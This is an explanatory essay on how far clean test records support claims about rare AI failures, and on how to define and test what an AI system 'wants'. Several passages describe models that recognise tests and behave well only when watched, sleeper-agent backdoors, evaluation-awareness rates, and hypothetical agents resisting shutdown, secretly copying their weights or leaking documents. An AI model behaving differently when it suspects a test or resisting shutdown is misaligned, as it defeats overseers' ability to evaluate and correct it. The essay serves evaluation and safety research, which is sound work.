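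Pierre-Simon Laplace used a prior on which all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n clean runs is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean runs is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m runs are clean after n clean ones:

P(next m clean, given n clean) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With this prior, there is about a 95% chance that p is below 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs, the next run has a 99.99% chance of being clean, and the next 10,000 have about a 50% chance of all being clean. For a day of 100 million conversations, the chance that all are clean is about one in 10,000. To be 95% sure of one clean day, the company would need 1.9 billion clean runs, or nineteen days of traffic.

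The formula goes to zero as m grows, so it gives "it will never do X" a probability of zero over an unlimited future, no matter how long the clean record is.

### Can "never" start above zero?

That zero comes from the prior. If all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the single value p = 0 has probability zero. Evidence cannot change this, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero.

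Popper denied that passing tests makes a law probable. He thought that every universal law about an infinite universe has probability zero. A universal law is true only if every case fits it. If each case independently has a 99% chance of fitting, the chance that a thousand cases all fit is about 0.004%, and for infinitely many cases it is zero.

Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of induction, got the same zero probability for universal laws from his own systems, but it did not trouble him. He thought people rarely need a law to hold in every case. An engineer who relies on a law of physics needs it to hold for the current bridge, and perhaps for every other bridge in their career, and the probability of that can be high.

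The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, who had worked on the problem with Dorothy Wrinch, took the opposite view. Scientists become confident in laws after enough evidence, which would be impossible if they initially gave those laws zero probability. He proposed that simple laws should start with a positive probability. Infinitely many laws can have positive probabilities if the probabilities shrink fast enough, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Popper objected that a simple law rules out more than a complicated one and should therefore be less probable.

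Jeffreys's case for allowing a positive prior seems stronger than Popper's case against it. Popper's multiplication works only if the cases are independent, meaning that seeing a million white swans would not make the next swan any more likely to be white. Anyone who thinks past cases are evidence about future ones rejects that assumption. But even if a positive prior is allowed, it may not be reasonable for a particular claim.

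Suppose a tester gives "p is exactly zero" a prior probability of π and spreads the rest evenly over the other values, as Laplace did. After n clean runs:

P(p = 0, given n clean) = π(n + 1)/(πn + 1)

With π at 1%, 10,000 clean runs raise the probability of "never" to 99%. As m grows, the chance that all m future runs are clean now levels off at 99% instead of falling to zero.

This surprisingly strong result depends heavily on how the rest of the probability is spread across possible failure rates. An even spread puts almost all of it on rates that 10,000 runs would easily have exposed. Suppose instead that the only alternative to "never" is "once in a million runs", and that both start at 50%. A model that fails once in a million runs would pass 10,000 tests 99% of the time. The clean record therefore raises the probability of "never" only from 50% to about 50.25%.

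For an ordinary language model, there is also a reason to give the hypothesis that a behavior has exactly zero probability a prior at or very near zero, since softmax gives every token some probability. A positive prior makes more sense for a limit in a conventional program around the model, such as an email tool that accepts only addresses on a list. Carnap's answer doesn't help much either, because it works for a small number of future cases, and a system with 100 million conversations a day produces a very large number even in one day.

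### A million years of flight tests

Aircraft engineers had to deal with these numbers decades before chatbots existed. The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from just one of the many systems on board.

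Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. A tester running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

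Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a version of Laplace's rule for continuous time. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another t hours is:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

With a weak prior, a system that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running for as long again. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must therefore have already seen a billion. A stronger prior would reduce the testing needed, but nearly all the confidence would then come from the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but tests for only a thousand must already believe in the million-hour median before testing.

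Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because testing tends to find the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

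A fix can also introduce a new fault, and becoming confident that it hasn't requires running the repaired program for a long time. This is a serious problem for AI companies because further training can change a model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. Clean runs of the old version are therefore only indirect evidence about the new one.

Testers can run chatbots much faster than people use them, which is an advantage over flight computers. In Butler and Finelli's example, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. They consider such figures optimistic, partly because systems that receive inputs less often usually need more time to process each one. Still, rarely used AI systems may be much easier to vouch for than popular ones.

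Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as good design, proofs and the developer's past successes, helps but cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They recommended, among other things, designing the surroundings so that the software does not need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate safety mechanisms. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 still recognised in 2010 that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

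### Estimating what has not happened yet

The rule of three uses only the number of clean runs, but testers often know more. They may have seen other failures, or know how close the model came to failing.

The statistician I. J. Good published a way to use other failures in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 conversations and sort the failures they find into kinds. Twelve kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet is:

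(kinds seen exactly once)/(number of runs) = 12/10,000 = 0.12%

To see why this works, suppose a kind of failure has probability q on each run. The chance that it is absent from n runs and then appears on the next is q(1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n runs is nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the first expression when q is small. Summing over all kinds of failure, known and unknown, gives the estimate.

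At 100 million conversations a day, 0.12% is 120,000 conversations a day with some new kind of failure. The method doesn't predict what those failures will be or how much harm they will do. It also gives an estimate of zero if no kind of failure has appeared exactly once, so the rule of three is a safer guide for an entirely clean record.

Jones and colleagues measure how close a model comes to failing by computing each prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. A tester who sees only refusals would treat two refused prompts as equally safe, even if the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering the first and a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering the second. Jones and colleagues also study how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

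Suppose, as a made-up example, that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹, or one in ten. To extend this pattern, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), because the highest score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

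They tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, they had a model write 100,000 prompts that tried to extract instructions. They then calculated how likely four models were to respond with a specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of that response among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they can lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

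Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 prompts would produce the harmful sentence if the model answered each prompt once. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A smaller experiment counted any sampled answer that contained a telltale keyword as a success. In that experiment, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some prompt would succeed in more than half of its runs.

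These results are useful because they can reveal a risk before any test has failed. They are much weaker support for the claim "less often than one in a hundred million". The experiments went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and a line through ten points becomes less reliable the further it extends.

### When tests and traffic differ

The calculations so far assume that testers draw their cases at random from the same mix of situations that the model will meet in deployment. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives a simple case where this holds. If a system answers 60% of the questions from a standard cybersecurity test correctly, it will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set.

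The number of runs can overstate the strength of the evidence. If a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each, there are 10,000 runs but only 100 draws from the mix of prompts. If some prompts always fail and the rest never do, a clean record shows only that no more than about 3% of prompts in the mix fail.

**New situations.** People find new uses for a model, connect it to new tools and ask about events that happened after the tests. Suppose 1% of the traffic is of a kind that the tests left out entirely. After 10,000 clean runs, the failure rate could be anything up to:

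0.99 × 3/10,000 + 0.01 ≈ 1.03%

That is about a million failures a day instead of 30,000. Running the old tests more times shrinks only the first term, so the bound never falls below 1%. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same warning about operating systems, whose reliability differed greatly from one site to another. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, but they suggest that companies can reduce the problem by testing on past queries or running a small public trial.

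Attackers search for the worst input instead of drawing prompts at random. If one prompt in ten million always gives X, a random test of 10,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including it. If an attacker finds that prompt and publishes it, it becomes far more common in the traffic than it was in the tests.

Testers can respond by searching too, and hours of search are then a better measure than the number of runs. If a skilled team searches for 500 hours and finds nothing, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives even odds that equally skilled attackers will find nothing in another 500 hours, assuming a constant chance of success per hour. The chance that they find nothing in 50,000 hours of combined searching is about 1%. Jones and colleagues add that searchers can look in the wrong place and miss a behaviour, or find one so rare that no ordinary user would meet it.

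**Models that recognise tests.** A model could contain a second, well-behaved model and return that model's answer whenever it recognises an input as part of a test. It handles all other inputs itself, and often gives X. If it recognises every test, its record will be clean whether there are a hundred tests or a billion. A harmless model would produce the same record, so the record gives no reason to think the model is harmless rather than well-behaved only when tested. The backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* worked in a similar way, with the year as the signal.

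Nobody has shown that ordinary models contain such a switch. If one did, the switch would probably miss some tests, so testing would still have some value. Suppose the model recognises 99% of tests and behaves in the other 1% as it would in real use. Then 10,000 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 100 would, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

### How well do models recognise tests?

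Current models are quite good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench* (September 2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model questions such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance.

The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model did best in each of the three families of closed models (from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

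Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also do not show whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In a separate experiment with transcripts of real coding sessions, six models answered "evaluation" about half the time. If models suspect tests that often in real use, a model that behaves well when it suspects a test would also behave well in much of deployment. But the questions may have made the models more suspicious.

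In a test described in a system card (a developer's report on a new model), Anthropic tempted models to take destructive actions. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being in a test in about 9% of transcripts, compared with roughly 1% for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of these remarks followed inconsistencies in the simulated environment, so a more convincing simulation might have prompted fewer.

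A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. *Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model's internal workings showed signs of suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts from a behavioural audit. The 1% rate came from a different test, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure how much the model left unsaid. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's rates of test awareness as significant and the awareness as "not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more than earlier models.

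The evidence so far suggests that awareness of being tested has a modest effect on a model's behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations of being in a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results hardly changed. It may therefore be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggested. Anthropic also offered a more innocent explanation, that the model spots misuse partly by suspecting a test, and would do the same with real users. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported only modest effects on behaviour, but called the trend worth watching.

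Testers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real conversations. For example, they can remove the model's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this leaves some clues. Even after models had rewritten the last nine messages, their judgments still depended partly on which model had produced the original conversation.

### What a clean record is still good for

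If the tests and the traffic differ by a limited amount, the rule of three still works with a wider margin. Suppose that no kind of situation is more than k times as common in deployment as it was in the tests. The failure rate in deployment is then at most k times the rate in the tests, so the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3k/n

With k = 10, 10,000 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The company has to defend its value of k with evidence about its users, and no such k exists for a kind of situation that the tests left out. It can keep checking after release by sampling real conversations and comparing them with the tests.

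Without a defensible k, the record still supports a claim about the test distribution. Another 10,000 situations from the same source would probably contain few failures or none. This is enough to catch a bad update, since a new version that fails the old tests has clearly got worse.

A clean record also rules out some possibilities, even if the model recognised every test as a test. A model that often gives X whether or not it suspects a test would have failed, and so would a model that could not tell which answers the testers wanted. The model that passed can behave well in those situations, but whether it will do so when it believes nobody is checking depends on what it is trying to achieve.

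## What kind of claim is "it wants Y"?

A claim that a system wants something is a claim about how it would act, including in situations nobody has tried. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended a view like this about human motives in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Later philosophers found that "would" is harder to explain than it looks, and that almost every want allows exceptions.

### Vanity and brittle glass

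The question "Why did the glass break?" has two good answers. One is that a stone hit it. The other is that it was brittle, meaning that it would shatter if hit hard. The impact was an event, while brittleness is a property the glass had all along, even in the years when nothing touched it.

Ryle thought that motives explain actions the way brittleness explains why a glass breaks. Suppose a man boasts to a stranger out of vanity. For Ryle, the boast falls under a law-like statement about the man: whenever he sees a chance of winning other people's admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. Ryle rejected the view that a feeling of vanity occurred in the man and caused the boast. The "whenever" in the law-like statement is a universal quantifier, like the one in the provisional definition of "it wants Y".

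Ryle's main argument was that nobody could test the view about hidden feelings. Even if the man reported an itch of vanity just before he boasted, any of many other things happening at that moment might have caused the boast. Ryle compared such guesses to "water-divining in places where well-sinking was forbidden". Yet people do discover each other's motives by looking at other occasions.

Ryle's example was a man who gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job in wartime. The motive might be patriotism, or it might be a wish to avoid military service. People can ask him, but he may not be frank, even with himself. They learn more from how he behaves elsewhere, such as whether he is generally timid or generally careless about money. Ryle thought an impartial observer usually judges a person's motives better than the person does.

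In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Daniel Dennett warns that Ryle was not trying to define vanity by inputs and outputs. No list of behaviours would define it, since a vain man might boast to one stranger and make a show of modesty to another, depending on what he thinks will impress them.

### Wanting and believing

Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith define desire partly in terms of belief. For Stalnaker, to want Y is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring Y about if one's beliefs were true. For Smith, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents his view, it is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring Y about. Without the reference to belief, a woman with a stutter would count as wanting to stutter, because she is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering.

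The role of belief also makes wants harder to infer from behavior. Someone who pours away a glass of water may badly want a drink but believe the water is poisoned. Any single act fits many combinations of belief and desire, so an observer needs evidence about both.

Some philosophers think that a disposition to act is not enough for desire. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who gets so nervous about it that he serves that way. He fits the definition, but he doesn't want to double-fault. On one rival theory, to want Y is to be disposed to feel pleasure when Y seems to be the case and displeasure when it doesn't. Holistic theories require enough of a set of features that includes action, pleasure and attention. These theories matter for whether an AI system can want anything, but the disposition to act is what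 matters for predicting what it will do.

### The match that never got wet

The simplest way to define a disposition is with a plain "if". With C for "it goes into water" and M for "it dissolves", a thing is soluble if C → M. But in standard logic C → M is false only when C is true and M is false, so it is true of anything that never goes into water. Rudolf Carnap's example was a wooden match that had burned up without touching water. By this definition the match was soluble. It was also insoluble, because "if it goes into water, it does not dissolve" is true of it too.

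This is the problem of the empty domain again, and it would make nonsense of claims about motives in situations that never arise.

Carnap's solution was what he called a reduction sentence. With S for "it is soluble":

C → (S ↔ M)

If a thing goes into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This sentence no longer implies that the match is soluble, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it doesn't determine whether a thing that never goes into water is soluble. Carnap accepted this limitation, but many other philosophers did not. The same limitation would be a problem for AI safety, where people mostly want to know about motives because of situations that have not happened yet.

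Philosophers therefore turned to counterfactual conditionals, which concern what would happen if something were the case. They write "if C were true, M would be true" as C □→ M. Stalnaker and David Lewis explained such statements with possible worlds. Roughly, C □→ M is true if M holds in the worlds most like the actual one in which C holds. In the nearest worlds where the match fell into a glass of water, it got wet and did not dissolve, so it was not soluble. On the simple counterfactual analysis:

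A thing is disposed to do M when C if and only if C □→ M

A log can establish a counterfactual about a situation that arose, because it records what the model did. For every other situation, we have to infer what the model would have done.

### When the test changes the result

The philosopher C. B. Martin found cases where the counterfactual is true but the disposition is absent, and cases where the reverse holds. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live just in time. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, so under the simple analysis it is live, even though it is actually dead. The device can also work in reverse and make a live wire go dead just before a conductor touches it.

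A test of an AI agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an operator's software loads a newer, more cautious version of the agent whenever someone is about to send a shutdown command. A tester who sends the command sees the agent stop at once, but learns nothing about the version that was running a moment earlier.

A mask blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. A glass surrounded by packing material is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if someone hit it. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison whose victim could take an antidote. An email tool that accepts only approved addresses could mask an AI agent's tendency to leak documents. The tendency would show if someone connected the agent to an ordinary email account.

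Lewis revised the analysis to deal with finks. In his version, a thing is disposed to do M when C happens if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C happened and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause M. The live wire with the reversed device now counts as live, because it would conduct electricity if it kept its free electrons. For a model, the natural candidate for B is its weights, so a tester has to make sure they stay the same throughout the test.

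Lewis's version doesn't deal with masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break when someone hits it. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* describes the conditional analysis as widely rejected, mainly because of finks and masks. But the philosophers Choi and Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They think a packed glass is disposed to break when someone hits it without the packing, but not when someone hits it with the packing in place.

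For AI, this dispute is mostly about which system a claim covers, as with the content filter. The agent whose email tool is restricted may not be disposed to leak documents, even if the model inside it is.

Lewis also described a case where something only looks as if it has a disposition. A man who hates styrofoam lives within earshot of a styrofoam dish. If someone struck the dish, he would hear the noise and tear it apart, so it would break even though it is not fragile. Similarly, a model might plead with a user not to shut it down because the user told it to play a character who fears death.

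### Thirsty people who refuse water

A thirsty person may refuse a glass of water because she has an operation in the morning, so her refusal does not show that she isn't thirsty. Accepting one drink does not prove thirst either, since a guest may take a glass just to please the host. "She wants water" is therefore not a strict universal claim, and the provisional definition of "it wants Y" was too strong.

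Ryle thought that a few people come close to the strict version, such as a miser who would die rather than lose his gold. In most people, motives conflict. Ryle described a man who is very avaricious and rather fond of gardening. He will probably keep his money even when a small financial loss would greatly improve his garden, but he is still fond of gardening. For Ryle, the strength of a motive is how much of a person's activity goes towards it and how often the person acts on it when it conflicts with other motives.

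There are at least three ways to allow for exceptions.

**All situations, other things equal.** On this reading, the system would act for Y in every situation where Y is at stake and nothing interferes:

∀s ∈ D(Y): nothing interferes in s → the system would act for Y in s

This fits the thirsty patient, because the operation interferes. But people can call anything interference. Critics say that "it would break, other things equal" then means only that it would break unless it didn't. A company could defend "our model wants to be honest" against any number of lies by finding something unusual about each conversation. The company can avoid this by listing in advance what counts as interference, such as an explicit instruction to play a liar.

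"It wants Y" could mean that the system would act for Y in more than half of the situations where Y is at stake. A few exceptions are consistent with this claim, but enough of them would refute it. This reading fails for wants that other wants usually outweigh. For example, someone may want to go home early every day but stay until six on most days because she wants to keep her job.

**A graded tendency.** David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a version of C that specifies everything that could affect the outcome. Context helps determine what proportion is suitable. Their account makes sense of comparisons, since one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a greater proportion of cases.

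It also handles what they call Achilles' heels. A sturdy concrete block may have one weak spot and split if it falls on that spot at exactly the wrong angle. That doesn't make the block fragile, even when it is about to fall that way. Likewise, if one strange prompt makes a model sabotage its user's code and no other prompt does, it would be odd to conclude that the model wants to sabotage code.

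Barbara Vetter leaves the trigger out of the definition. On her view, fragility is a disposition to break, closer to "it can break" than to "it would break if someone hit it". A thing is fragile if it breaks in a large enough proportion of the relevant cases, whatever causes the break.

Graded readings suit language models, because sampling makes their behaviour vary by chance even in a fixed situation. Alan Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* is about dispositions that a thing has even though it might not display them when the trigger occurs. He uses them to argue against both the simple analysis and Lewis's. If a model shares a password in 90% of runs when a user asks for it, it surely has a tendency to share the password, but we can't say that it would do so on the next run.

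The main difficulty with proportions is choosing how much each case should count. Suppose an agent resists shutdown in 5% of situations where it has finished its task and in 80% of situations where it has not. If 900 of 1,000 test situations come after the task is finished, the agent resists in 12.5% of them. If 900 come before the task is finished, it resists in 72.5%. The agent is the same in both tests, but on the "most situations" reading it wants to keep running only in the second. Counting every possible prompt equally would not help, since most possible prompts are gibberish.

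The graded reading still seems the most useful of the three for testers, provided they state the mix of situations. They should also vary what competes with Y. If a gardener never buys orchids at £500 but always does at £5, his refusals at the higher price are better evidence of his other wants than of whether he likes orchids.

### The coin at the end of the level

Two different wants can produce exactly the same behaviour in every situation on record. The standard AI example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles through automatically generated levels. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to make rewarded behaviour more probable. The agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at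 the right-hand end of the level during training.

"It wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" both predict that the agent will run to the right in every training level. No number of additional training levels of the same sort could favour one description over the other.

A level with the coin somewhere else does separate them. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles. So it had kept its skill at the game, but the coin was not guiding it. Ryle recommended the same method for the man with the government job. If two motives explain the same act, we can look for an occasion on which they would lead to different acts.

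The result is strong evidence against "it wants the coin", but it doesn't prove "it wants to go right", because the agent might be heading for the wall at the end of the level. The table shows what each description predicts and includes a mirrored level as a possible further test.

| Level | "It wants the coin" | "It wants to go right" | "It wants to reach the end wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin by the end wall, on the right (training) | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
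| Coin halfway along | Goes to the coin | Runs past the coin | Runs past the coin |
| Start on the right, coin and end wall on the left | Runs left | Stays on the right | Runs left |

A mirrored level might be so unfamiliar that the agent falls into the first pit, which would reveal nothing about what it wants. The test situation has to be new enough that the descriptions predict different behavior, but familiar enough for the agent to play competently.

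Which wants we attribute to an agent depends on which beliefs we attribute to it. Another possible explanation is therefore that the agent wants the coin, but believes that the coin is always at the far right and doesn't recognise the one it runs past. This seems needlessly complicated for such a simple agent, but a mistaken belief is often a good explanation of what a language model does, since it can describe its surroundings and be wrong about them.

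However many tests the agent takes, some rival descriptions will fit all the results. If no level has had a purple sky, one of them is "it wants to go right except in levels with a purple sky". People reject such descriptions as arbitrary, usually rightly. But the descriptions that cause trouble are the ones nobody thought of, and before the experiment "it wants to go right" could easily have been one of them. Developers can at least design training to distinguish between the descriptions they do think of. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

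Some descriptions of a motive can be true together. Ryle imagined a man who digs in a ditch to find insect larvae, wants to find them so that he can learn what they live on, and wants to learn this so that he can test a theory about natural selection. All three are his motives, each more general than the last. Similarly, an agent could go right in order to get the coin. Testers can tell whether going right is only a means by setting up cases where it no longer leads to the coin.

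### Putting a number on a tendency

Researchers have begun to measure propensities with the mathematics of exam scoring. In the usual model of an exam, the chance of a correct answer rises with the candidate's ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a propensity can be too strong for a task as well as too weak. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

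They therefore give each question a band of propensity levels, from a lower limit b₁ to an upper limit b₂, within which a system is likely to answer correctly. With θ for the system's propensity and a for how sharply the chance falls at the limits:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The factor A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and another adjustment makes the curve steeper for narrow bands. For the question about money, they put the limits at −3 and 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. If the basic slope is 1, a system at −1 is certain to choose correctly, a system at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and a system at 3 about 4% of the time. If the upper limit is infinite, so that no level is too high, the formula becomes the ordinary model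 for abilities.

This is a graded reading of "it tends to". It is ambitious because a single number is supposed to determine the system's chances on every question about risk.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied the model to four propensities: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They used about 250 multiple-choice questions for each propensity and kept them easy so that wrong answers would reflect bias more than lack of ability. They tested 12 language models first without special instructions and then with seven sets of instructions, ranging from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other.

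The estimates of θ mostly followed the instructions, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity. One exception was the model Nemo, whose estimated introversion hardly followed them (0.12). These results show that the method can detect a shift. But a model that gambles because a prompt tells it to resembles the styrofoam dish, so the scores without instructions are better evidence of the model's own tendencies. Without instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on the risk scale, close to the reckless end.

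They also asked whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. A classifier predicted results from ratings of the 18 abilities that each question required, and then from the same ratings plus ratings for propensities. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, the extra ratings usually raised the classifier's AUROC (0.5 is chance) by 0.02 or 0.03. On six existing benchmarks, the average gain was 0.019 when the classifier was tested on a benchmark it had not seen in training, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. There was no significant gain when it had already seen questions from the same benchmarks.

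These gains are small, but they appeared on unfamiliar tasks, where predictions are most useful. However, they concern correct answers to written questions. Predicting whether an agent will hide a mistake from its user may be much harder.

In October, a team that overlaps with the first released a much larger set of materials. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and psychopathy, with 8,376 multiple-choice items. One language model wrote each item for a target range of levels, and a second model then assigned the item a range without seeing the target. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both ends were within one level of the target for 83.2%. For psychopathy, only 6.2% matched exactly.

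Romero and colleagues stress that this comparison checks only whether the materials are consistent. It doesn't estimate any system's propensities, and there is no independent standard for the right ranges. Whether the battery measures anything like a need for power will depend on whether its scores predict how systems behave elsewhere.

### What models answer and what agents do

Multiple-choice items have a more general weakness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers about described scenarios are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model would act.

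In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells the model that it works inside an AI company, that an email has revealed that its weights will be retired tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent really in that position would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a new model version and a list of files. Nobody would mention copying. The agent would have to work out that the email concerned it, think of copying itself and carry out the plan over many steps, with the result of each step affecting the next.

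They cite several findings to support the argument. Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another, at least one answer is a wrong forecast of what it would do. In other studies, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. In another, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent.

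Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Their case against treating an answer as a forecast is strong, and it matches Ryle's view that people's statements about their own motives are only a starting point. Their case against using answers as one clue among several is weaker. Psychologists accept a questionnaire about extraversion if people with high scores behave in a more extraverted way. Researchers could check AI questionnaires the same way, by giving a model the questions and then putting an agent built on it into realistic versions of the scenarios. They would still have to find out whether the agent recognised those scenarios as tests.

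### Reading a motive from the inside

If researchers could find a motive in a model's internal workings, they might not need to infer it from a collection of cases. Ryle's objection to hidden causes doesn't rule this out, because he was objecting to passing feelings that nobody could check, whereas the weights are a lasting structure that anyone with access can examine. They are more like the molecular structure that makes glass brittle, which explains how the glass would respond to blows nobody has struck. In CoinRun, for example, it would be very informative to find that the part of the network that sets the agent's direction takes no input from the image of the coin.

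There is some evidence that tendencies can be located in this way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that in each of 13 open chat models, one pattern of internal activity controlled whether the model refused a request. Suppressing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the behaviour by changing the pattern.

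Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a simple detector, built without examples of the trigger, could predict from a backdoored model's internal activity when the model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. But they warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they had planted the backdoors. Access to the weights and the training data also helped in the experiment with the hidden aim.

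All this is encouraging, but refusing requests is a fairly simple tendency, and researchers had planted the hidden aims and backdoors. Nobody has yet found a mechanism that would make a model pursue an aim of its own by whatever means were available. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that researchers do not yet understand models' internals well enough to use them to evaluate safety rigorously.

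Internal evidence also depends on cases. Researchers identify a pattern as "refusal" by comparing the model's activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers. As with the sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they still have to test whether the pattern works the same way on new inputs.

### Can a model want anything?

Attributing wants to some systems explains nothing. A program that picks every token at random will occasionally print a plea for its life, but attributing a want to it would not help anyone predict what it prints next. By Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's practical standard, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict how it tends to behave. The CoinRun agent meets this standard for the goal "go right", at least within its game.

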